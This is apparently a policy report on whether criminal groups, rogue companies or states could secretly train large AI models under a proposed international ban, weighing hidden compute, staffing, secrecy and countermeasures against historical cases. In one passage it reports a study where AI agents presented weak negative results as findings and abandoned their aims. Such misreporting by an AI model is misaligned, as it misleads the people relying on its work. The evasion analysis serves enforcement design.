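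Teague and colleagues estimated how much the heat would warm the water's surface, to judge whether satellites could detect it. In calm inland water, 150 MW would raise the temperature by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, more than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C in the steadier parts of the ocean. In most coastal waters, though, currents would spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make a similar noise.

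The building work would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of this kind. Commercial ships also carry transponders that broadcast their position. Few shipyards can make the pressure vessels, and those that can are large. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state could manage such a project, and that even a state would find it easier to hide a data centre on land.

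Criminal groups are unlikely to attempt this, but the distinction between building a site and running it also applies on land. Even if a large data centre looked ordinary once it was running, building it would require a grid connection, building permits and deliveries of transformers and cooling equipment. The outside firms or officials involved in each of these could report it.

### Many small sites instead of one

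In Rahman's model, published by MIRI in May 2026, the upfront hardware cost of training dispersed across small, unregistered sites is under $2 million for 10^24 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP. These figures exclude all other costs and are for runs of up to two years.

The estimates go well beyond anything anyone has done. The largest real dispersed training run used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the ban's limit and less than a two-hundredth of 10^26. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with small models and at most 16 copies training at once, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. It seems fairly safe to conclude that dispersed training could exceed the ban's limit, since that requires only about twice the compute of the largest real run, but the $3.8 billion figure is much less certain.

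Some assumptions favour the secret developer. The model assumes the developer has all the good training data it wants, can go up to two years without being caught, and uses sites that always finish their work on time. Other assumptions may be too cautious, because the methods are still improving and the largest real run went better than the model predicted.

Dispersal also makes the resulting model worse. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with 2×10^25 FLOP. A single cluster with about $160 million worth of chips could complete that normal run in 180 days. Dispersed training might therefore help a group break the law cheaply, but it looks like a very expensive way to approach the frontier.

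It would also involve more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit every site, and that the organisers could never be sure all of them would keep quiet. MIRI has since changed its draft so that owners must register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power. MIRI says this would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

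### Which countermeasures would work

Rahman rates six measures against dispersed training, supposing that governments put them into effect:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as computing power | Medium | Medium | Low |
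| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the two that concern the internet. Speed limits get a high rating against non-state groups only on the assumption that a government could impose them, which Rahman considers infeasible.

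These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested them. MIRI also campaigns for the ban, so it has an interest in showing that governments could enforce it. But Rahman's main finding goes against that interest, because it was that dispersed training could get past MIRI's own draft.

The registry's high rating seems too generous for the first years of a ban. The registry includes location checks, which today's chips can't perform, and a group could use older chips missed in the initial count. A registry would still make dispersed training harder than ordinary training, because dispersed training is less efficient and so needs more chips for the same result.

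Whistleblower programmes rate low against states because one country's programme can't easily reach people working on another country's secret project. A criminal group usually has no government protecting it, though it might buy protection from corrupt officials, as the Prince Group allegedly did when it paid for warnings of police raids. The high rating against non-state groups therefore depends on local authorities being willing to act on what an informant tells them.

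## Recruiting and keeping a technical team

A group with chips and a building with power would still need people who could train a large model, and any of them could become an informant. Perhaps 20 to 40 experienced people could carry out a training run near the ban's limit, while the largest runs have involved hundreds. Criminal and terrorist groups have completed difficult technical projects, but mostly by buying existing equipment or following known methods.

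### The jobs and the number of people

A large run involves five kinds of work:

- Data: collecting text, removing duplicates and rubbish, and choosing the mixture the model learns from.
- Training software: dividing the model among the chips so that they spend little time waiting for one another.
- Cluster operation: finding faulty parts, replacing them and restarting the run.
- Experiments: training small models to choose the settings for the large one.
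- Post-training: fine-tuning the finished model to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems.

Companies rarely say how many people worked on a model, but papers describing models usually list the contributors. The table draws on the papers for Meta's OPT-175B (2022), first LLaMA (2023) and Llama 3 (2024); DeepSeek's V3 (2024); and OLMo 2 (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

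| Model | Compute of the largest version (FLOP) | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | About 4×10^23 | 19 |
| LLaMA | About 6×10^23 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 | About 1.2×10^24 | About 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3×10^24 | About 200 |
| Llama 3 | About 4×10^25 | More than 500 |

These lists indicate team size only roughly. DeepSeek's includes people who labelled data or handled business matters, while the short lists leave out most of the staff who built and maintained the machines. Still, 40 people or fewer seem to be enough for a training run near the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, if someone else operates the data centre.

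The smallest teams also had unusual experience. Two researchers who had worked on LLaMA left Meta and founded the French company Mistral AI with a researcher from Google DeepMind. Their first model, Mistral 7B (2023), outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size, and its paper lists 18 people. A gang that hired 18 capable programmers who had never trained a large model could not expect the same result.

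### What the papers leave out

Some skills, known as tacit knowledge, come only from practice and are hard to write down. In AI training, much of this knowledge concerns what to do when a run goes wrong.

Meta's engineers published their logbook for OPT-175B, which gives an unusually full picture of such problems. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, on 992 chips. The model's errors also rose sharply several times for no obvious reason, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, changed the settings and tried again. Such a rise can come from bad data, a faulty chip or an unsuitable setting, or it may pass on its own. Someone has to judge the cause and whether to intervene while the whole cluster sits idle or keeps damaging the model.

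This barrier has fallen since 2022. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model while training V3. The Allen Institute has published the data, code and training logs for OLMo 2, whose largest version took slightly more compute than the ban would allow. A team aiming just above the limit could therefore follow a complete public recipe. Nobody has published anything comparable for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, where interruptions would be far more frequent. A group that wanted to match the frontier would have to hire people who had worked on such a run or learn from expensive mistakes.

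### What a criminal employer would have to pay

MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million in six months, according to Epoch AI. Their share-sale documents list 385 employees at MiniMax and 883 at Z.ai. Both companies therefore spent about $165,000 a year per employee, including share awards, averaged across office staff and researchers. American developers pay more, commonly advertising salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, before shares. The few most sought-after people can be offered far more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

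An illicit employer would have to match the lawful salary and also compensate engineers for the risk of prison. Suppose an engineer can earn $300,000 a year lawfully, and each year on the secret project carries a 10% chance of arrest followed by ten years in prison. The engineer's expected loss of earnings is 10% of $3 million, or $300,000, for each year on the project. The group would have to offer $600,000 a year just to match the lawful job financially, and most people would want much more than that to risk prison. Recruits would also have to trust the group to pay them, because they couldn't sue if it didn't.

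At $1 million per person a year, a team of 20 would cost $20 million. That is the Prince Group's whole project budget in the cautious estimate and a fifth of its budget in the middle one. A team of 200 would cost twice the middle estimate.

A ban would make recruiting easier in some ways and harder in others. It would put many researchers out of work, and some might accept jobs they would refuse today. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that the coalition fund places for former AI developers in safer research, partly because this would make them more expensive for others to hire. Its draft would also make it a crime to help with banned research anywhere in the world, so an engineer who moved abroad would still risk arrest. The proposal is aimed mainly at rogue states, but a gang would be recruiting from the same small pool and, unlike a state, couldn't offer a passport or protection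 from extradition.

Recruiters could also lie about the job. In June 2026 the Mexican newspaper Crónica reported that drug cartels recruit software engineers by offering inflated salaries on ordinary job sites, and that some of the engineers learn who employs them only after they are involved. The article attributes this loosely to intelligence agencies and gives no pay figures. Lying could work on electricians or on technicians who replace parts, since a manager can tell them that the building is a bitcoin mine. It would work less well on the engineers in charge of the training run, who have to know how many chips it uses and for how long, and could work out from this that it was illegal.

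### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that made nerve gas, is probably the best-documented case of a non-state group trying to do advanced technical work in secret. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the sect's weapons programmes from interviews and letters, many with members on death row. The sect had far more freedom than a secret AI project would have under a ban, because the Japanese police paid it little attention for years.

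It also had scientists and plenty of money. Its inner circle included a physicist, a virologist, a chemist and a doctor. Danzig and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that the factory it built to make the nerve agent sarin cost about $30 million, including its contents. The work lasted, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1995.

The biological programme failed. The sect sprayed what it believed to be deadly material around Tokyo and at two American naval bases, and apparently harmed nobody. The chemical programme succeeded on a small scale. Sarin from the sect's laboratories killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but the $30 million factory never produced any sarin.

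Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, wrote in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that part of the difference was that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses, not bacteria. The sect's best chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, learned much of what he needed from published papers.

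Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. A company or government can advertise for the specialist it needs, but Aum's leaders gave each task to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same dilemma, unless a state helps them. Rank added to the problem. Endo kept control of the biological programme through repeated failures because of his high rank in the sect, which he owed largely to his religious and fund-raising record. Tsuchiya had little say because he was junior. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara.

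The factory is the closest parallel to a large training run. One member, Tomomasa Nakagawa, blamed its failure on managers who tried to copy a laboratory process at industrial scale without knowing how to run such a project. A team that had trained small models and then bought 26,000 chips could make the same mistake.

AI training is easier than Aum's biological work in one respect, because it gives clearer feedback. Nobody in the sect could tell whether an attack had failed because of the bacteria or the sprayer, and secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion. An AI team can measure its model's errors throughout the run and compare the finished model with free ones on public tests. It would soon know if something was wrong, though it might not know how to fix it.

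Aum's failures don't prove that a better-run group would fail. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes them as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Nakagawa thought the factory would have reached mass production within a few more years, and Danzig and colleagues stress how stubbornly the sect returned to the work after each setback. Aum needed more time, but even occasional police attention disrupted its programmes. When its leaders feared a raid, they dismantled equipment and destroyed material. A group that did this to a training cluster would lose months of work.

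### The Zetas' radio network

In the 2000s, Mexico's Gulf Cartel and its armed wing, the Zetas, built a private radio network that covered most of the country. Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, who owned a small radio shop in Texas, led the work, according to Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico*. He and a team of specialists started in one border city around 2004 and had equipment working in most Mexican states by 2008. They used ordinary commercial radios, hid towers in the jungle, powered many of them with solar panels and managed thousands of handsets by computer. The cartel probably spent tens of millions of dollars on the network.

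So a criminal group can pay for a large technical project and keep it going for years. But Del Toro Estrada relied on equipment that lawful manufacturers already made, some of it hijacked from telephone companies. Unlike a training run, the network also didn't need all its parts to work at once. The cartel could build it one town at a time, and each new section was useful immediately. When the Mexican military pulled down towers, the cartel put up new ones.

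Many accounts add that the Zetas kidnapped engineers to maintain the network, and engineers did disappear. Gunmen took nine Nextel telephone technicians from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo in June 2009, and Popular Science reports that at least 27 other engineers and specialists later vanished across Mexico. According to an earlier report carried by WFSU (2011), at least 13 mobile-phone technicians were abducted in the north-east over two years, and none had come back alive.

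The evidence that the missing specialists worked for the cartel is much weaker. WFSU's report says they apparently did, while Popular Science says only that it is possible. In Motherboard's *Radio Silence*, the wife of one specialist thinks his knowledge may have been the reason he disappeared. No returned captive seems to have described such work. Criminals in those areas also kidnapped people for ransom, or killed them on suspicion of helping a rival. The case therefore shows what a cartel could achieve with hired specialists, but provides little evidence of what it could get from captive ones.

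### Cocaine submarines

Traffickers have also built their own submarines, some well made. In July 2010 police in Ecuador, using information from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, seized a diesel-electric submarine about 30 metres long at a jungle shipyard near the Colombian border. It had a periscope and air conditioning and could apparently travel fully submerged, but the police found it before its first voyage.

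Most of the craft are much cruder fibreglass boats that ride so low in the water that they are hard to see, and their crews travel in cramped, dangerous conditions. In November 2019 three men took one across the Atlantic to Spain with about three tonnes of cocaine. They sank it close to shore, and Spanish police arrested them.

Crude boats are good enough because a vessel costing about a million dollars can carry a cargo worth tens of millions. Traffickers can afford to lose several, and the builders learn from each one that arrives. A secret AI team could learn similarly from small experiments, which are cheap to repeat, but it could not treat a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars as one attempt among many. Boat builders can also take engines, navigation equipment and the basic principles of hull design from legal industry, whereas the methods behind the strongest AI models are company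 secrets.

### Why captives would be poor researchers

The scam compounds of South-East Asia show that criminals can organise forced labour on a large scale. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online fraud. But supervisors can teach that work in days, give people scripts to follow and count the money each person brings in. If a worker escapes or collapses, another can take over the conversation.

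An unwilling AI engineer would be far harder to supervise. Training goes wrong often enough that a captive could slow the work or quietly damage the model and blame the hardware. Only another expert could detect this, and the group would have to trust that expert. Engineers also need access to computers and usually to the internet, which gives a captive many ways to call for help.

Coercion can produce original work in the right conditions. The Soviet Union held aircraft and rocket designers in prison laboratories in the 1930s and 1940s, and Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber in one of them. But the state had hundreds of experts to choose from, could check their work in its own factories and could reward them with release. A gang holding three or four abducted engineers would have none of these advantages.

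### Could AI do the experts' work?

A serious objection is that AI systems may soon supply the missing expertise. An AI agent is a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, for instance by writing programs, running them and correcting its own mistakes. If agents could do most of the work, a group would need fewer specialists and could share less of its profits with staff.

Anthropic's figures support this. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May. In a September post, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These are a company's claims about its own product, and Anthropic used its own models to make the September ratings. Its staff also still supervised the work.

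An independent test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, points to a limit. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

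The agents did all the engineering without human help, but Kirgis and colleagues rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, despite repeated criticism in their own automated reviews. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Nearly all the same failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

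Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models could do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The results are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because an agent may lead many well-defined tasks at a company whose researchers choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

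How much agents would help an outlaw group depends on its goal. Exceeding the ban's limit with a published recipe is mostly engineering, which the agents did well. Agents have also beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed score to improve, such as speeding up the training of small models. With such help, a handful of competent people might manage a run that would otherwise need 20, although nobody has shown that an agent can keep a run going for months on thousands of chips as some of them fail. Surpassing the frontier would require new methods, and in this test the agents couldn't do original research of the necessary quality.

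The group would also have to obtain the agents. Under the MIRI draft, businesses could still sell access to agents as good as those available when the ban began. But a customer who used one to organise a large training run would reveal the plan to the company providing the agent, which could refuse or call the authorities. The group could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but that would take up some of its chips, and the model would probably be less capable. If the ban came later, better agents would already be in circulation, so the shortage of experts would do less to stop the group.

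### How long a team could keep quiet

Whistleblower schemes depend on somebody being willing to talk. If each person has the same chance *q* of revealing the project in a year, and each decides independently, the chance that *n* people all stay silent for *t* years is

*P* = (1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*)

With *q* at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| People who know | Silent for one year | Silent for two years |
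|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

The 1% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At 0.1%, 200 people would have a 67% chance of staying silent for two years. At 5%, even 20 people would have a 36% chance of staying silent for one year.

Leaks may not be independent either. A team of relatives or fellow believers might all stay loyal or all lose faith, which makes a large group more likely to keep the secret than the formula implies. Unpaid wages or a violent boss could turn many people against the project at once.

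Criminal groups can frighten people into silence. Aum's leaders killed a member who wanted to leave after seeing a friend's accidental death and its cover-up. But fear can stop working once someone is arrested. After his arrest in 2008, Del Toro Estrada gave American investigators information about the network he had built, and he served less than four years.

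## Companies that break the ban

A company that had trained large models before the ban would already have most of what a cartel would have to acquire: chips, engineers, training data and a power supply. Nobody would question where its money came from. But governments would know its name, its addresses and roughly how many chips it had bought.

### What a company already has

| Requirement | A cartel | A company with a large AI business |
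|---|---|---|
| Money | Has to launder it | Has clean money, which auditors can trace |
| Chips | Has to find sellers | Has chips, which appear in sales records |
| Building and power | Has to arrange both without raising questions | Has both, at addresses inspectors know |
| Data and methods | Depends on what others publish or leak | Has its own, including unpublished methods |
| Staff | Has to recruit people who will risk prison | Employs experts, who took lawful jobs |
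| Secrecy | Starts out unknown to inspectors | Is among the first places inspectors visit |

The largest developers have far more hardware than they would need. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 8% of the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could repeat the largest known training run in 180 days, and all of them could do it in two weeks. Of the barriers in the table, only secrecy is as high for such a company as it is for a cartel.

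OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. A secret project at either would have to get a cloud company's help or deceive one. Companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, wouldn't have this problem.

### A developer with a hidden project

A developer could misuse chips that it had registered, or keep some off the register.

Registered chips would be under constant watch. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could measure power and heat, and rerun some of a company's declared work to check the result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off. Baker and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around the technical checks until researchers develop those checks much further. In the first years, the coalition would have to rely more on on-site inspectors and on staff willing to talk.

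A company that kept chips off the register would have to explain why its declaration didn't match the sales records. Scher and colleagues want authorities to collect several years of these records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, then compare them with what each company declares. The records would be least reliable for chips that had changed owners several times before the ban.

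Unlike a cartel, a developer could also start from its own best model. In 180 days, 260 H100s could do ten times as much fine-tuning as the draft allows, and the result might be better than any model in lawful use. A company that already had one of the best models might therefore spend much less to surpass them than anyone else would spend to match them.

It is unclear how much ability such a run would add. It might add very little if the company had already fine-tuned the model with far more compute before the ban. But Scher and colleagues worry that someone could find a much more effective way to fine-tune, perhaps with little warning. Such fine-tuning seems the most worrying thing a rogue developer could do, because it needs so few chips.

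### A cloud company that sells unregistered computing

CoreWeave, now one of the largest AI cloud companies, began as a cryptocurrency miner. Other miners have moved into AI because they already had buildings with large power connections. If a company like this kept some chips off the register, it could rent them to a developer or a gang, who would then not need their own smugglers, building or electricity contract.

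The owner would give up lawful income of about $46 million a year, assuming 2,600 H100s in constant use at $2 an hour each. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could make obeying the ban more attractive by buying chips or subsidising electricity. An illegal customer would have to pay more than the owner could make lawfully, including any such government support.

That calculation could change if chip rents collapsed. A ban would stop much of the training and research that AI developers now do on rented chips. A cloud company with large debts and half-empty data centers might then accept customers it would refuse today.

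A provider that advertised to strangers to find those customers would clearly be taking a large risk. Scher and colleagues propose sting operations, in which police pretend to buy or sell chips. They rate stings and black-market monitoring as very useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s, which satellites would miss, though these ratings are their own judgement.

A criminal group could avoid that risk by owning the provider, much as the Prince Group allegedly owned its mining companies.

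### A firm that moves abroad

A firm might instead move to a country outside the agreement. Its staff could take their knowledge with them, but the chips would be harder to move. Members would normally refuse any sale or transfer of AI chips to a non-member, and officials would go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop chips from leaving. Customers in non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too.

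The new host would therefore need its own chips, which is why the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips join the agreement.

The host government's willingness to enforce the ban would matter as much as its supply of chips. Most of the checks that work against a criminal group depend on local authorities. If the government knowingly tolerates a project, the firm loses its main reason to hide, and foreign police can't raid it. Even if the firm still pays for everything itself, other governments would have to put pressure on the host, turning a private crime into a dispute between states.

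Under the MIRI proposal, members would refuse to import AI services developed in non-member countries, so a company that develops AI there would lose most of its customers. The proposal's rule against helping with banned research also covers a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work done on its own territory.

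The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about researchers moving to rogue programmes, because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful could make a large difference. Besides threatening arrest and offering safer jobs, the coalition would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. It could also interview former AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

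If pressure failed, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The draft authorises such measures against "a State or other actor", so members could target the firm itself. A member that wanted to leave the agreement and become a haven would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

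North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. But it could produce its own nuclear material, whereas hardly any country could make its own AI chips. The MIRI measures would probably work against a small country with few chips, but they would be much weaker against a nuclear-armed state that already had a large stock of them.

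### Auditors, lenders, insurers and staff

A company that stayed in a member country would depend on outsiders, such as auditors, that a cartel can do without. Auditors check that the assets in a company's accounts exist, and 2,600 H100s worth $81 million are hard to overlook. But auditors work from samples and from documents that managers give them, so a careful fraud could get past them.

Lenders may check a company's chips closely if the chips secure a loan, because they need to know which ones they could seize. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as security. An insurer needs a similar list, and may refuse to pay for a fire at a site the owner had concealed. The MIRI draft gives lenders and insurers no duties, but governments could require both to compare their lists with the chip registry. A firm with plenty of cash could avoid these checks by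 not borrowing and by leaving the hidden chips uninsured.

Under the draft, the United States and China would also place their own people as auditors inside selected organisations, including some that had done AI research before the ban.

Suppliers and employees could also report the firm. The draft would protect both, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The firm's engineers could find lawful work elsewhere and would have less reason to fear violence than a gang's recruits. But a company can staff the project with people it has trusted for years, and some may own shares that the ban has made nearly worthless.

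### Earning money from an illegal model

A firm that sold access to an illegal model would let customers, rivals and inspectors test it. If the model was clearly better than any model from before the ban, they would ask how the firm had made it.

The firm could keep the model to itself and use it to trade shares, design drugs or write software. A trading firm might find this easiest, because it already keeps its methods secret and doesn't have to show anyone a product. A trading firm could realistically develop AI too, since DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of AI chips. But the model would still need chips to run on, and inspectors would be checking the work on any registered cluster.

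A company could also pass the model off as a lawful one. The draft allows companies to improve the instructions they give an old model, because this leaves its weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues expect that new techniques of this kind could make an old model perform much better on some tests. A company could therefore claim that better instructions caused a sudden improvement. Inspectors could check this claim if they had a record of the old model's weights from the start of the ban.

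Whether any of this would pay depends on what the firm has to lose. It would break the ban for profit only if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *L*

where *p*, *V* and *C* are the chance of success, the extra profit and the cost, as before, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss if that happens. For a firm that owns its chips, *C* is mainly the rent it gives up, or about $225 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose *p* is 50% and *q* is 20%. A firm with a $10 billion business to lose would need *V* to exceed $4.5 billion. A firm that the ban had already ruined would need only $450 million.

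These numbers are invented, but they suggest which companies to watch. A large company with many lawful products has good reason to obey the ban, so the more likely offender is a failing developer or cloud company with plenty of chips and little left to lose.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows that a large company can keep an illegal project secret for years. In 2006 its engineers realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet new American pollution limits and still attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised an official test and reduced the pollution controls at other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

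*How VW Paid $25 Billion for 'Dieselgate' — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018) reports that prosecutors identified more than 40 people who took part. They worked in at least four cities, for three of the group's brands and the parts supplier Bosch. Suppliers can thus help a company break the rules, as well as report it. Another supplier, the engineering firm IAV, helped design the software and agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

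Outsiders exposed the fraud. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of the cars, which an environmental research group had paid for. Volkswagen then misled regulators for over 18 months. The regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, and in August 2015 a Volkswagen engineer confessed to them.

Volkswagen's secret lasted longer than the formula for silence in the last section would suggest. If each of 40 people had a 1% chance of talking in any year, the chance of all of them staying silent for nine years would be about 3%. Many joined late, so the true chance was higher. Still, a rate nearer 0.2%, which gives roughly even odds, may be more realistic for loyal employees of an ordinary company. But Volkswagen is famous partly because its secret lasted, and frauds that leak early attract less attention. Its engineers also had no offer of asylum and didn't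 believe that their software might kill everyone, either of which might have led someone to talk.

The fraud was easier to hide than a training run in some ways, because it needed no secret building, extra electricity or missing hardware. It was harder to hide in another way, because anyone could buy one of the cars and test it. Outsiders would have nothing to test if a firm used an illegal model only internally. Regulators got a truthful answer only after 18 months of delay, and a 180-day training run would have finished long before then. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, if the United States and China both agreed to the inspection.

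Punishment depended heavily on the country. The fraud cost Volkswagen more than $25 billion in the United States, and two engineers there went to prison. In Europe, where Volkswagen had sold 8 million of the cars, it had paid governments nothing by February 2018. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion later that year. Germany doesn't normally extradite its citizens outside the European Union, so most of the people charged in America stayed beyond the reach of its courts. A German court convicted four former executives in 2025, after a trial that DW says lasted almost four years, and sentenced two of them to prison. Evidently, a government can be slow to punish an important employer even when it has the same law.

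### The Khan nuclear network

The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan shows what private firms can contribute to a forbidden project. Khan left a Dutch engineering company in December 1975 with copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He also took contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In July 1976, Pakistan's prime minister gave him control of the country's enrichment programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*, he later built his smuggling network from contacts he had made while buying for that programme. From the late 1980s, the network sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

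Private companies made many of the parts. One company, Scomi Precision Engineering, was part of a publicly traded Malaysian group. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it agreed to make thousands of aluminium components of 14 types, up to about 15% of all the components the network wanted for Libya. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and electrical equipment, which travelled to Dubai under false papers. A front company there sold Scomi's parts to Libya as "used machinery" under a $100 million contract, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*.

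Some of the nuclear network's suppliers knew what they were helping to build, while others, including Scomi, said they didn't. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes how the network drew in businessmen "wittingly or unwittingly", including an engineer in South Africa whom it approached through a dinner party in Dubai.

The network broke up in late 2003. In October, officials at an Italian port seized Libya-bound centrifuge parts in boxes with Scomi's logo. In December, Libya gave up its nuclear programme, and its records identified the suppliers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* recounts. Pakistan admitted Khan's role in early 2004, then pardoned him and kept him under house arrest for five years.

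The case shows that ordinary firms will make parts for a banned project if each sees only a small piece of it, and that such trade can last well over a decade. A secret AI project could buy transformers and cooling equipment in the same way. The chips would be harder to buy this way, because very few manufacturers make them and they are recognisable as AI chips.

The A. Q. Khan network gives little support to the idea that private groups could run a banned programme without a state's help. Khan's expertise, contacts and protection came from Pakistan's state weapons programme, though how much the country's leaders knew about his sales is disputed. His known customers were also states, and one of them, Libya, never built a bomb despite having nearly complete centrifuges and a warhead design.

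### How long a head start in chips would last

For a company that obeyed the registration rules, the advantage of owning chips would last only until inspectors arrived. The draft sets a deadline of 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect to find the largest almost immediately and the smallest only after two years. The table compares their schedule with the time each cluster would need to train a model, on their favourable assumption of half speed in an 8-bit format:

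| H100s | Expected registration | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

Many companies could exceed the legal limit before inspectors reached them, but none of the clusters in the table could match the largest known run in that time. If registration went as planned, only a firm that had hidden its chips would keep its advantage for long.

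The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects hardware outside the coalition to lose its value as chips wear out and become obsolete. But under a successful ban, chips would become obsolete slowly, because new ones would hardly be better than old ones. Even at the pessimistic failure rate used earlier, half of a hidden stock would still work after seven years. If training methods still improved by 50% a year and the firm could learn them, it could train better models each year despite losing chips.

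Satellites would probably miss a hidden stock of 2,600 H100s. Allowing for failures, these chips could complete a training run of nearly 4×10^25 FLOP in two years. That is about eight times the compute used to train OpenAI's free model, but less than a tenth of the largest known run. Matching the largest run within two years would take about 35,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

A hidden head start could last five to ten years if it depended only on the hardware, but the risk of someone talking would probably limit it more. If 40 people knew and each had a 1% chance per year of talking, the secret would have a 6% chance of lasting seven years. The Volkswagen case suggests a lower rate, which would raise that chance to 57%.

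## Using, copying or stealing existing models

A group could avoid training a model by paying for access to a commercial one, from about $20 a month, or by downloading a strong one for free. Copying or stealing a better one is harder, but still far cheaper than frontier-scale training. Criminals already use commercial and free models, but there is no public evidence that any gang has trained a large model from scratch.

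| Route | Rough cost | Skill needed | What the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a commercial model | $20 to several hundred dollars a month | Almost none | The best models on sale, with safeguards and a provider that can close the account |
| Buying a criminal chatbot | $13 to $200 a month | Almost none | Usually a free model or a resold commercial one |
| Running an open-weight model | From about $140,000 a year for rented chips | One or two engineers | A model some months behind the best, with removable safeguards |
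| Distilling a stronger model | Perhaps $400,000, plus a model to start from | A team that can train models | Part of the stronger model's ability |
| Stealing weights | Perhaps $1 million, plus chips | Expert hackers or an insider | One of the best models, with no provider watching |
| Training a frontier model | $5 billion to $12 billion | Hundreds of people | A new model as good as the best |

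### What criminals buy and sell

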